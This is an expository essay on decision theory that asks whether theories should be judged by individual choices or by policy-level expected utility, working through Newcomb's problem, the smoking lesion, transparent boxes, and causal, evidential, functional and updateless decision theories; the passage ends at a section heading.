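# Judging a decision theory by its total expected utility rather than choice by choice

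## Acts, policies and the theories that choose them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires, when she does not know what will come of her choices. Philosophers have proposed several competing theories and disagree about how to test them. One test is whether each choice a theory recommends is the best one available in the agent's situation. The other is how much utility an agent who follows the theory can expect across all the situations she might meet. A theory that does well on one test usually does well on the other, except in a family of problems where somebody predicts what the agent will choose and acts on the prediction before she chooses.

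### Expected utility

Almost everyone in the debate starts from expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella when she thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. If she brings it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it behind, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry with nothing to carry if it doesn't (utility 10).

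- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter, not only their order. Suppose she minds getting wet less and values free hands less, so that the three outcomes are worth 4 (dry with umbrella), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry without). She still ranks them in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

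The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P_A(o) × U(o), where U(o) is the utility of the outcome and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. Decision theories disagree mainly about what "on the supposition that" means, though the disagreement doesn't matter in simple cases like deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Utility need not be money, and it need not be selfish, since an agent may assign high utility to someone else's good fortune. The examples below use dollars as a stand-in for utility, so a second thousand dollars is worth exactly as much as the first.

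### Acts, policies and theories

An act is a single choice in a particular situation, such as taking the umbrella this morning. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. A walker whose barometer reads either low or high has four policies to choose from: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only on a low reading, or take it only on a high one. A decision theory is a general account of rational choice. Together with an agent's beliefs and desires, it determines a policy, so two walkers can follow the same theory and still have different policies if only one of them hates getting wet.

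Act-level evaluation means judging each act by its expected utility in the situation where the agent chooses it, given all she then knows. Policy-level evaluation means judging a whole policy by its expected utility over all the situations that might arise, and judging acts only as parts of that policy. Each situation is weighted by its prior probability, which is the probability the agent gives it before she observes which situation she is in.

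Suppose the barometer reads low with probability 0.6, and that rain has probability 0.9 after a low reading and 0.15 after a high one, which fits the original 0.6 for rain overall. On a low reading, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 1. On a high reading, taking it has 5 and leaving it has 8.5. Judged act by act, the walker should take it on low and leave it on high. The policy that does this has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 6.4, against 5 for always taking it, 4 for never taking it and 2.6 for leaving it on low and taking it on high. The policy made of the best acts is also the best policy, because the barometer's reading does not depend on how the walker would respond to it. She can therefore improve her policy at one reading without changing how often she meets either.

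In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) describes choosing between the tests as choosing what to vary in an experiment. A pharmaceutical researcher varies the medicine and observes the effect on the disease. A decision theorist running the same kind of trial in thought can vary the act while holding fixed everything the act does not cause, or vary the theory the agent follows and let everything the theory affects change too. Both methods give the same result in the walker's case.

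### Newcomb's problem

For other agents it does make a difference. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and she knows that nothing she does now will change what the boxes hold.

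| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked his readers only to have enormous confidence in the predictor's forecasts. Later writers usually supply a figure, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use 99%. Here, that figure means that 99 in 100 people who take only the opaque box find it full, and 99 in 100 people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty. In Nozick's version, tossing a coin does not help, because the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will let chance decide.

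There are two arguments about what to do, and each looks conclusive until one reads the other. The first is a plain expected-utility calculation.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing does much better. With these payoffs, it comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

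The second argument does not depend on the predictor's record. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. If it contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Two-boxing leaves the agent $1,000 better off in either case, so decision theorists say it dominates one-boxing.

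Dominance arguments can go wrong, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in either case, and that he should therefore not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. It is hard to accuse the two-boxer of the same mistake, because her choice does not change how likely the million is to be in the box. It only changes how reasonable it is for her to think that it is there.

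Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* brought Newcomb's problem to a wide public, and many readers wrote in. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's comments on the letters. Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both, while the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Many one-boxers supposed that two-boxers hoped to outwit the predictor. Nozick pointed out that someone who takes both boxes on grounds of dominance fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks it the right choice.

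### Evidence and causation

The two arguments correspond to two readings of "on the supposition that". In evidential decision theory (EDT), the phrase refers to ordinary conditional probability. The agent considers how probable each outcome is given that she performs the act, counting everything the act is evidence for, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so an agent who follows EDT makes the first calculation, $990,000 for one-boxing against $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

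Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the things she can't influence, uses the same probabilities for every act, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full.

- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

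Whatever p is, the second line is larger by $1,000, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. This is the dominance argument restated as an expected-utility calculation. CDT and EDT both maximise expected utility and differ only in the probabilities they use to calculate it. When an act is neither a cause nor a sign of the state of the world, as with umbrellas and rain, they give the same answer.

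The usual reason for preferring the causal reading, even though it costs a million dollars, is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is correlated with lung cancer but does not cause it. An arterial lesion causes both. People with the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them get the cancer, which is always fatal, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. An agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke?

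If 99% of smokers had the lesion and 99% of abstainers lacked it, the evidential sums would be 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for smoking and 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for abstaining. These are Newcomb's numbers, and on the evidential reading she should abstain. But abstaining would not protect her, because she either has the lesion or lacks it, and in both cases smoking leaves her better off by the value of a smoke. Most people who consider the case conclude that a correlation should not guide choice when the act does not affect the thing it is correlated with. Nozick had used a similar case, about a man who gives up the scholarly life he would prefer because a taste for scholarship is a sign of a fatal gene he may have inherited, and called the man's reasoning "perfectly wild".

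Some evidentialists dispute this result, arguing that the agent already learns from her craving whatever she could learn from smoking, so the act brings no further bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that such versions of EDT recommend smoking, but point out that the same versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theorists think the lesion case settles Newcomb's problem, since the money, like the lesion, is in place before the agent chooses. Nozick also thought dominance applied to both kinds of case, but he warned against deciding a hard case merely by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, because whatever makes one easy and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. One possible difference is that the predictor worked out what the agent would decide, which a lesion does not do.

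### Two newer theories

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, builds on that difference. The agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that has the highest expected utility, supposing that a different output would also change the result wherever else the procedure is run or predicted. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because a different output would have meant a different prediction. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because her procedure's output doesn't affect whether she has the lesion.

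Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In its later and now usual form, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, then does whatever that policy assigns to her situation, even if she has observed something that would make another act look better.

UDT thus has policy-level evaluation built in, whereas agents who follow CDT or EDT pick the best act given their probabilities at the moment of choice. Newcomb's problem is the simplest case where this difference matters. A problem is Newcomb-style if its outcome depends partly on a prediction of what the agent will choose. In some versions both boxes are transparent, and in others the predictor is a blackmailer looking for someone who will pay. In all of them the agent's disposition to choose helps determine which situation she ends up in,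 unlike the walker's disposition in the barometer example. Suppose the causal decision theorist is right that anyone standing in front of the boxes does best to take both. People who take both can still expect $11,000, while people who take only one can expect $990,000. The question is then whether a theory can be worse than a rival even if each act it recommends is the best one available in the situation where the agent chooses.

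## How Newcomb's problem led to judging procedures instead of acts

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The taunt rests on an argument against CDT, which goes as follows when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.
2. The agent knows this before she chooses.
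3. An agent who cares only about money is irrational if she knowingly picks the option whose takers end up much poorer on average.
4. So it is irrational to take both boxes, and CDT is wrong to recommend it.

Two-boxers accept the averages, and the problem stipulates what the agent knows, so the dispute is over premise 3. Being rich doesn't always show good sense, since someone can win a lottery she was foolish to enter. But luck doesn't explain the two-boxers' results, because they do badly time after time and expect to.

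Premise 3 has a different weakness. It comes close to assuming that EDT is correct, because the average return to the people who take an option is the option's expected utility as EDT calculates it. Wells makes this complaint in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* and then restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem than people who follow CDT, and the one-boxer claims that the best explanation is that EDT gives better advice. Meacham (2009) makes a weaker claim in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He thinks that if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than the followers of another, we have a prima facie reason to favour the first theory, which other considerations might outweigh.

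### What the two-boxers answered

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, concluded instead that if somebody is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed, and added that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so taking only the opaque box would have left them with nothing. The reason they are not rich, he wrote, is that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call the money a "pre-reward", since it was there before the choice and was not caused by it.

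Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least accept that a predictor can make rational people poor. He imagined a predictor announcing that it will leave a million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT condemns, whichever choice that is. If EDT condemns taking one box, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers, so taking one box is strong evidence of a million and EDT recommends it after all. The same reasoning applies if EDT condemns taking both. If the two choices tie, the predictor never leaves a million, but then taking both is better by $1,000 and there is no tie. The predictor therefore can't carry out its announced policy. So an evidentialist never expects a rich reward for the choice she considers irrational, whereas a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem does. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the argument was a standoff, because each side can consistently keep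 its own view of whether the one-boxers' millions prove anything.

Meacham finds the causal theorists' answer unsatisfying because it shows that they can consistently explain why they are poor, which nobody had disputed. It gives one-boxers no reason to stop thinking that the poverty counts against causal theorists.

Greene objects to a stronger version of the answer, on which the predictor rewards people *for* being irrational. The predictor puts the million in the box if it forecasts one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. A predictor who looked for irrationality as such would create a different problem. Greene reads Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis, as claiming only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. Even this weaker claim assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that "it rewards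 irrationality" may be a good explanation of how a theory we already know to be bad does well in an isolated case, but they argue that it begs the question when used by itself against a new theory. Greene thinks someone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should simply admit that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem, without blaming the predictor.

### Did everyone have the same chance?

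Wells defends the two-boxers by arguing that the comparison of incomes is unfair. In his example Bluecomb, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if it judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue grows rich and Green doesn't because Blue has better opportunities, even though Blue chooses badly by giving up $1,000 each month for no reason.

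Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan. It fills the box if the scan shows some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that the best explanation of the one-boxers' wealth is then the same as in Blue's case, that they have the property and people with the property get the chance to win a million. He thinks success can be a sign of rationality, but only when everyone has the same opportunities.

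The comparison with eye colour is limited because a one-boxer's opportunities, unlike Blue's, depend on how she is disposed to choose. If she had become a committed two-boxer before the scan, she would probably have found the box empty, unless the scan was a poor way to predict her. Blue could have been a committed two-boxer for life and still found a million in the box each month. Wells treats the two cases alike because he follows Lewis in counting as the agent's "circumstances" everything that her present action does not causally affect, including the past scan. A one-boxer can reply that the full box was part of what her way of choosing achieved. The equal-opportunity defence therefore explains why a causal theorist need not give in to the taunt, but it assumes the causal account of what an agent controls, which brings back Lewis's standoff.

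Wells also gives a case that turns the taunt against EDT without relying on uneven opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. After the coin lands, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay. If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take the box for free, the predictor turns a light on. If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay, the predictor turns the light off. Otherwise, it tosses another fair coin to decide whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

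For simplicity, we can treat the predictor as perfect. If the light is on, paying indicates that the predictor forecast payment, so the cheque is certainly there and the net gain is $3,000. Taking the box for free indicates that the predictor forecast that instead, which leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an expected gain of about $2,667. An agent who follows EDT therefore pays. If the light is off, taking the box for free indicates a certain loss of $4,000, while paying indicates an expected loss of about $3,667, so she pays again. She knows in advance that if she looks, she will pay and lose $2,000 on average. She therefore prefers to spend $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, for an average total loss of $1,000. An agent who follows CDT looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, gaining $1,000 on average.

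This result counts seriously against EDT, because the coin gave everyone the same chance of the cheque. But it doesn't support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Someone who compared whole policies in advance would also be willing to look at the light, and would take the box for free, because her policy couldn't change how the coin landed. Comparing policies therefore gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's original problem and the same answer as CDT in the cheque case.

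Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* examines several attempts to define a fair comparison. It is a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Chloe proposes comparing their results over a long series of games in which each finds the million equally often. In the series Chloe expects to face, the million is there one time in ten, and she wins $1,000 more per game than a one-boxer would.

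The proposal fails in a game with two doors. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects Chloe not to open. If she always opens the black door, the money will usually be behind the white one, so opening the white door in those same games would have earned her an average of $80 a game instead of $20. The same is true with the colours reversed, so both choices fail her test. Erica's deeper objection is that the predictor would keep mispredicting a player who always opened the white door in Chloe's games. To give the two players the same opportunities, Chloe has to make one of them predictable and the other not, which isn't a fair comparison either.

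Chloe finally drops the appeal to equal opportunities and measures how much wealth a choice creates, which is the difference between what an agent gets and what the other option would have got her in the same circumstances. On average, Erica has $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 of it behind. Chloe has only $101,000 available on average, but she takes all of it. We judge heirs similarly, by what they did with their fortune rather than how large it was.

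Gallow describes a case in which Chloe's test recommends the option that earns less on average. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take Y, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take X average $10 and people who take Y average $20. Chloe's test recommends X because someone who takes X gives up $10 on average by not taking Y, while someone who takes Y gives up $70 by not taking X. Her answer to the taunt is coherent but doesn't convince Erica, and it requires her to stop expecting rational people to end up with more money, even over a long run in which they know what is going to happen.

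### When the agent can see inside the boxes

The argument from riches, which evidentialists use against CDT, can also be used against them. Gibbard and Harper described a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box before she decides whether to take the thousand as well. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent.

If the agent sees the million, taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, the amounts are $0 and $1,000. Because she can see what the box contains, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor foresees this, so agents who follow either theory nearly always see an empty box, while agents who would leave the $1,000 nearly always see the million.

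An agent has four policies to choose from. Suppose the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if it forecasts that she would take only that box. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Her chance of seeing a full box is then 0.99 if her policy is to take only that box when it is full, and 0.01 if her policy is to take both. The prior values of the four policies are as follows.

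| If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | Expected value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Takes one | Takes one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to take the thousand only when the million isn't there. How well it does depends on what the predictor forecasts. If the predictor forecasts only what the agent will in fact do, either forecast would come true, because she takes one box if the predictor has put the million in it and both if it hasn't. Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor would leave her box empty. She would then get $1,000, and only people who take one box no matter what they see would get the million.

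Gibbard and Harper meant the case as a warning that if one-boxers' wealth shows that one-boxing is rational in the original problem, it also shows that it is rational to leave $1,000 behind with the million in plain view. They expected evidentialists to find that conclusion as absurd as they did. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica does find it absurd. Fred left the thousand behind in the transparent game and is now richer than she is, but she refuses to compare herself with him because he saw a million and she saw an empty box, so they had different evidence and faced different choices.

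Her answer keeps EDT consistent, but an evidentialist still has reason for concern before she sees what the boxes contain. Wells describes a version in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist agent knows that if she looks she will take both boxes, and that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. At 99% the figure is $979,000, the full difference in expected payoff between taking one box and taking both in the original problem. By her own calculation, she would gain almost $1 million by being someone who looks and still takes one box, but she can't recommend that act to herself once she has looked.

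Lewis's proof does not apply to an agent who has already seen the contents. It relies on the agent being uncertain, when she chooses, whether the million is there, so that a promised reward for one choice would count in favour of that choice.

In the original problem, CDT and EDT assign different probabilities to the million, so their dispute seems to be about the right kind of expected utility. With transparent boxes, both theories assign the million the same probability, 1 or 0, and their followers still end up poor. Switching from causal to evidential probabilities doesn't help an agent who compares acts and treats what she has seen as settled. The million goes to agents with a certain policy, and only a comparison that starts before they look takes this into account. The case matters so much to defenders of policy-level evaluation because it separates their view from both EDT and CDT.

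Some people find the policy-level answer natural. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught turned out to be evidentialists. Many of them favored one-boxing because a commitment to it makes the million likely to be there. After some discussion, they agreed that this reasoning also supported taking one box when both are transparent.

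### Changing what the experiment varies

Greene bases a method on his comparison with the drug trial. Which choice does better depends on what the experimenter varies and what stays fixed.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act does not cause | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Everything the act is not evidence about | Take one | Take both |
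| The decision theory | Everything the theory does not cause | Take one | Take one |

The top row shows CDT's verdicts and the middle row shows EDT's. In the bottom row, the experimenter gives different agents different theories, lets the predictor study the agents, and sees who ends up with more money. This is still a causal experiment, because an agent's theory helps cause the prediction. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causes can endorse one-boxing, and that treating Newcomb's problem as a dispute over two kinds of expected utility has been a distraction.

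One difficulty is that decision theorists judge an agent by what she believes, while an experiment measures what actually happens. Nozick's original story includes only the agent's confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine the actual payoffs. Greene therefore has the experimenter construct a situation in which the objective chances match the agent's beliefs, and work out the average results there. He argues that everyone who says one-boxers tend to be richer has implicitly done this already. The method also gives the right answer about the smoking lesion. The agent believes that neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so in the constructed situation, a theory that requires her to abstain deprives her of the pleasure of smoking without protecting her from anything.

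The experiment has to begin early enough to capture all the effects of whatever it varies. An experiment that varies acts begins when the agent can act, while one that varies theories begins when she can adopt a theory. In Newcomb's problem, this must be before the prediction, though she need not know then that anyone will make one. But if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory had no influence on it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would measure the merits of whatever produced the agent, not the rationality of her decisions, so his causal argument for one-boxing doesn't extend to it. Yet it is hard to see why an agent who faces the same boxes, with the same confidence in the predictor, should care how old the forecast is.

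Greene's main reason for varying theories is that false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd to add rationality to the list. If we make agents equal in all those respects, the ones who do best ought to be the rational ones. A causal theorist will answer that a theory can be a good one to have adopted last week without being right about what to do now. The experiment measures very well how good a theory is to have adopted, but it can't by itself show that this settles whether the theory is right about what to do now.

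Some prediction problems favour two-boxers. In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon predicts what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. It puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicts she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it predicts she would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge case, because the prediction isn't about that choice. If the demon is right 99% of the time, people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem average $991,000 in the Revenge case, and people who would take one average $11,000. Someone equally likely to face either problem would average $500 more as a two-boxer. Greene excludes problems that reward agents for the theory they hold, but this demon, like Newcomb's predictor, responds only to a predicted choice. Schwarz sees no reason to call the case more unfair or far-fetched than the original. If he is right,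 anyone who claims that one-boxers do better in general has to say how likely each problem is.

### From plans to decision procedures

CDT itself recommends committing to one-boxing if the agent can do so before the prediction. Such a commitment is called binding if it is irrevocable. According to Schwarz, an agent who has bound herself makes no decision when the time comes, but takes one box like an automaton carrying out a plan. He concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing but could not rationally *decide* to. Decision theorists have proposed a series of theories meant to secure the same money for an agent who is still deciding.

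David Gauthier made an early attempt in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Most of the book is about bargaining between people who would each gain from breaking their word, and its central figure is the constrained maximiser, who keeps to agreements that it was worth her while to make. Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if an agent who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other disposition, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational too. Greene restates the idea as a rule about plans: if at some time it maximises expected utility to follow a plan that includes a later act, then the agent should perform that act when the time comes. (Gauthier later revised his view.)

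Gauthier's rule doesn't specify which earlier time to judge plans from, so it can support either answer. The best plan includes taking one box if plans are judged before the prediction, but taking both if they are judged after it, even if the agent has yet to reach the boxes. Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* also identified important problems in Gauthier's formulation and offered a repaired one. Fisher thought that appeals to intuition could not settle whether his theory or CDT was right, and he defended his own by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people want a notion of rationality.

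In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen describes a resolute chooser, who resolves to follow a plan when she sees that it is best and acts on that resolution when the choice arrives. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor dropped at a point in time, because the chooser judges later acts by how good they looked from that point. If she learns about the boxes before the predictor makes its forecast, she resolves to take only one and gets the million. But in the standard story she first learns about the predictor when someone offers her the boxes, so she has made no resolution, and McClennen's theory agrees with CDT that she should take both.

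Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, replaces the resolution she made with the one she would have made. The agent considers comprehensive strategies, which are policies covering every decision problem she could face. She evaluates them by her initial credences, the probabilities she would have had before any evidence, and then acts as the best strategy requires. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

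CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × u(wᵢ)

Here each wᵢ is a complete way the world might be, u(wᵢ) is its utility, and ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in that world on the supposition that she follows the strategy. An agent who is unsure what her initial credences were averages over the candidates. This formula differs from the ordinary one for expected utility by evaluating a strategy instead of an act and using initial credences instead of current ones. Because it uses initial credences, seeing the million no longer gives the agent a reason to take both boxes. She also needs no advance notice of a problem, because her strategy already covers it.

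The colon in the formula leaves open whether the supposition is causal or evidential, and Greene argues that neither reading gives the right results throughout. On the evidential reading, the agent abstains from smoking because a strategy of not smoking is evidence that she lacks the lesion. On the causal reading she smokes, but her choice of boxes depends on how probable it is that the prediction has yet to be made. Suppose it is made at noon on 1 July 2017. A one-boxing strategy can cause a favourable prediction only if she adopts it before then, and her initial credences are formed without any evidence about the date. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should take one box only if the probability that she is in time is above 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. It is hard to see where such a probability could come from. Greene adds that even if it existed, moving the prediction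 nearer to the start of the period in which she might find herself could lower it enough to make her take both boxes, though a theory that recommends one-boxing would make her just as rich as before.

UDT, which Dai had proposed the year before, has much the same structure, but Dai treated the agent as a computation and her choice as its output. If the output were different, the forecast would therefore be different too, and the agent doesn't have to ask whether noon has passed.

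FDT adopts this kind of supposition and tries to say when a prediction depends on a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum. Anyone supposing that one gave a different answer would suppose that the other did too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two physical systems that compute the same function, and it weakens as the predictor's model gets less accurate. The agent's decision has no such relation to the lesion.

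Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a thought experiment about a follower of CDT who is offered two commitments. She can commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, and to not smoking before the cancer has spread. She would accept the first, because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. So even by CDT's standards, the two cases differ in a way that matters to a decision. A causal theorist can agree and attribute the difference to timing, since committing early causes the prediction and choosing late does not. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should get the same benefit without committing in advance. On their theory, it makes no difference whether the predictor made its forecast yesterday or before she was born.

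FDT avoids the problem about dates but raises another. To evaluate her options, the agent must consider what would be true if a fixed function gave an output that it does not give, which is like asking what would follow if a correct sum had come out differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares's defence of FDT, acknowledges that a full statement of the theory needs an account of such logically impossible suppositions. The theory also needs a measure of how similar two algorithms must be before one counts as a copy of the other, and the paper leaves both to future work.

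## What gets added up, and with what weights

Defenders of FDT and its relatives say that people who follow these theories do better overall. Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on this claim. They argue that everyone, whatever theory they hold, would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. They think it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had reason to hide from their children. But people can "do better overall" in several senses, and FDT's followers do not do better in all of them.

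### What "more utility" can mean

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) collected the phrases the FDT paper uses to describe success. These phrases suggest at least six standards of success.

- Utility over a lifetime. The remark about the daughter belongs here, and MacAskill thinks this is the paper's most common meaning.
- Average utility over repetitions of one dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares use this standard when they ask what sort of agent would do best in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem.
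- Utility "in expectation". They say this of FDT's followers in the transparent-box problem, without saying at what time one should calculate the expectation.
- Utility in practice. They turn to this after arguing that every theory has its own notion of dominance, so that dominance can't decide between theories.
- Utility in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand.
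- Utility in worlds other than the agent's own. Their agent picks the act that goes with the best hypothetical world, even if it brings her little in the actual one.

MacAskill objects that which theory has the highest lifetime utility depends on what the world is like and on who is evaluating the theories. If he didn't know what was in the opaque box, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT and took only that box. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would treat them as settled and hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes.

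Counting repetitions has the same ambiguity, though it sounds more exact. Suppose an agent plays the transparent-box game 100 times against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. This could fairly describe two situations. If each game starts before the forecast, someone who leaves the thousand whenever the million is there, and takes it otherwise, can expect $99,001,000 in total, while someone who always takes both can expect $1,100,000. If each game starts with a full box already in view, leaving the thousand earns $100,000,000 and taking both earns $100,100,000.

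### Two totals

Whichever phrase we begin with, we have to decide whether the mix of situations changes when the policy does. If it can change, the total is

V(π) = Σₛ P(s given π) × u(s, π(s))

If the mix stays the same for every policy, the total is

W(π) = Σₛ w(s) × u(s, π(s))

π is a policy, s is a situation, and π(s) is the act that the policy assigns to s. u(s, a) is the expected utility of doing act a in situation s. The weights w(s) are never negative and add up to 1. For the walker with the barometer, the two totals are equal because a low reading has probability 0.6 whatever she would do in response.

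Under W, the best policy is simply the best act in each situation. To prove this, let π* be the policy that assigns to every situation an act with the highest u there. For any other policy π,

W(π*) − W(π) = Σₛ w(s) × [u(s, π*(s)) − u(s, π(s))]

The weights are nonnegative, and so is each bracket, because π*(s) is a best act in s. So the sum can't be negative, and no policy beats π*. Conversely, if a policy assigns an inferior act to some situation with positive weight, replacing that act with a best one raises W by the weight times the gain and changes no other term, so the original policy was not optimal.

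The proof does not work for V, because changing the act in one situation may change the weights on all the terms. An act that gains $1,000 in a situation can also make the agent much less likely to face that situation. Act-level and policy-level evaluation can therefore disagree only when the weights depend on the policy.

This conclusion assumes that the payoff in a situation depends only on that situation and the act chosen in it. Counterfactual mugging, discussed in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), seems to break the assumption. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing,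 although the chance of heads is one half under both. We can fit the problem to the formula by including Omega's prediction in the description of the situation. A policy of paying then gives a weight of one half to "heads, and Omega predicted payment", while a policy of refusing gives that weight to "heads, and Omega predicted refusal", which pays nothing.

Newcomb's original problem needs a different adjustment, because the agent can't tell a full box from an empty one and her policy has to assign the same act to both. The proof then shows that the best policy by W is the best act given what she can observe. If w(full) is her probability that the box is full, W reproduces CDT's calculation and favours two-boxing. V, whose weights change with her choice, reproduces EDT's and favours one-boxing. So we can restate the dispute about the opaque box as one about whether the weights should change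 with the choice.

### Three ways for a policy to affect the weights

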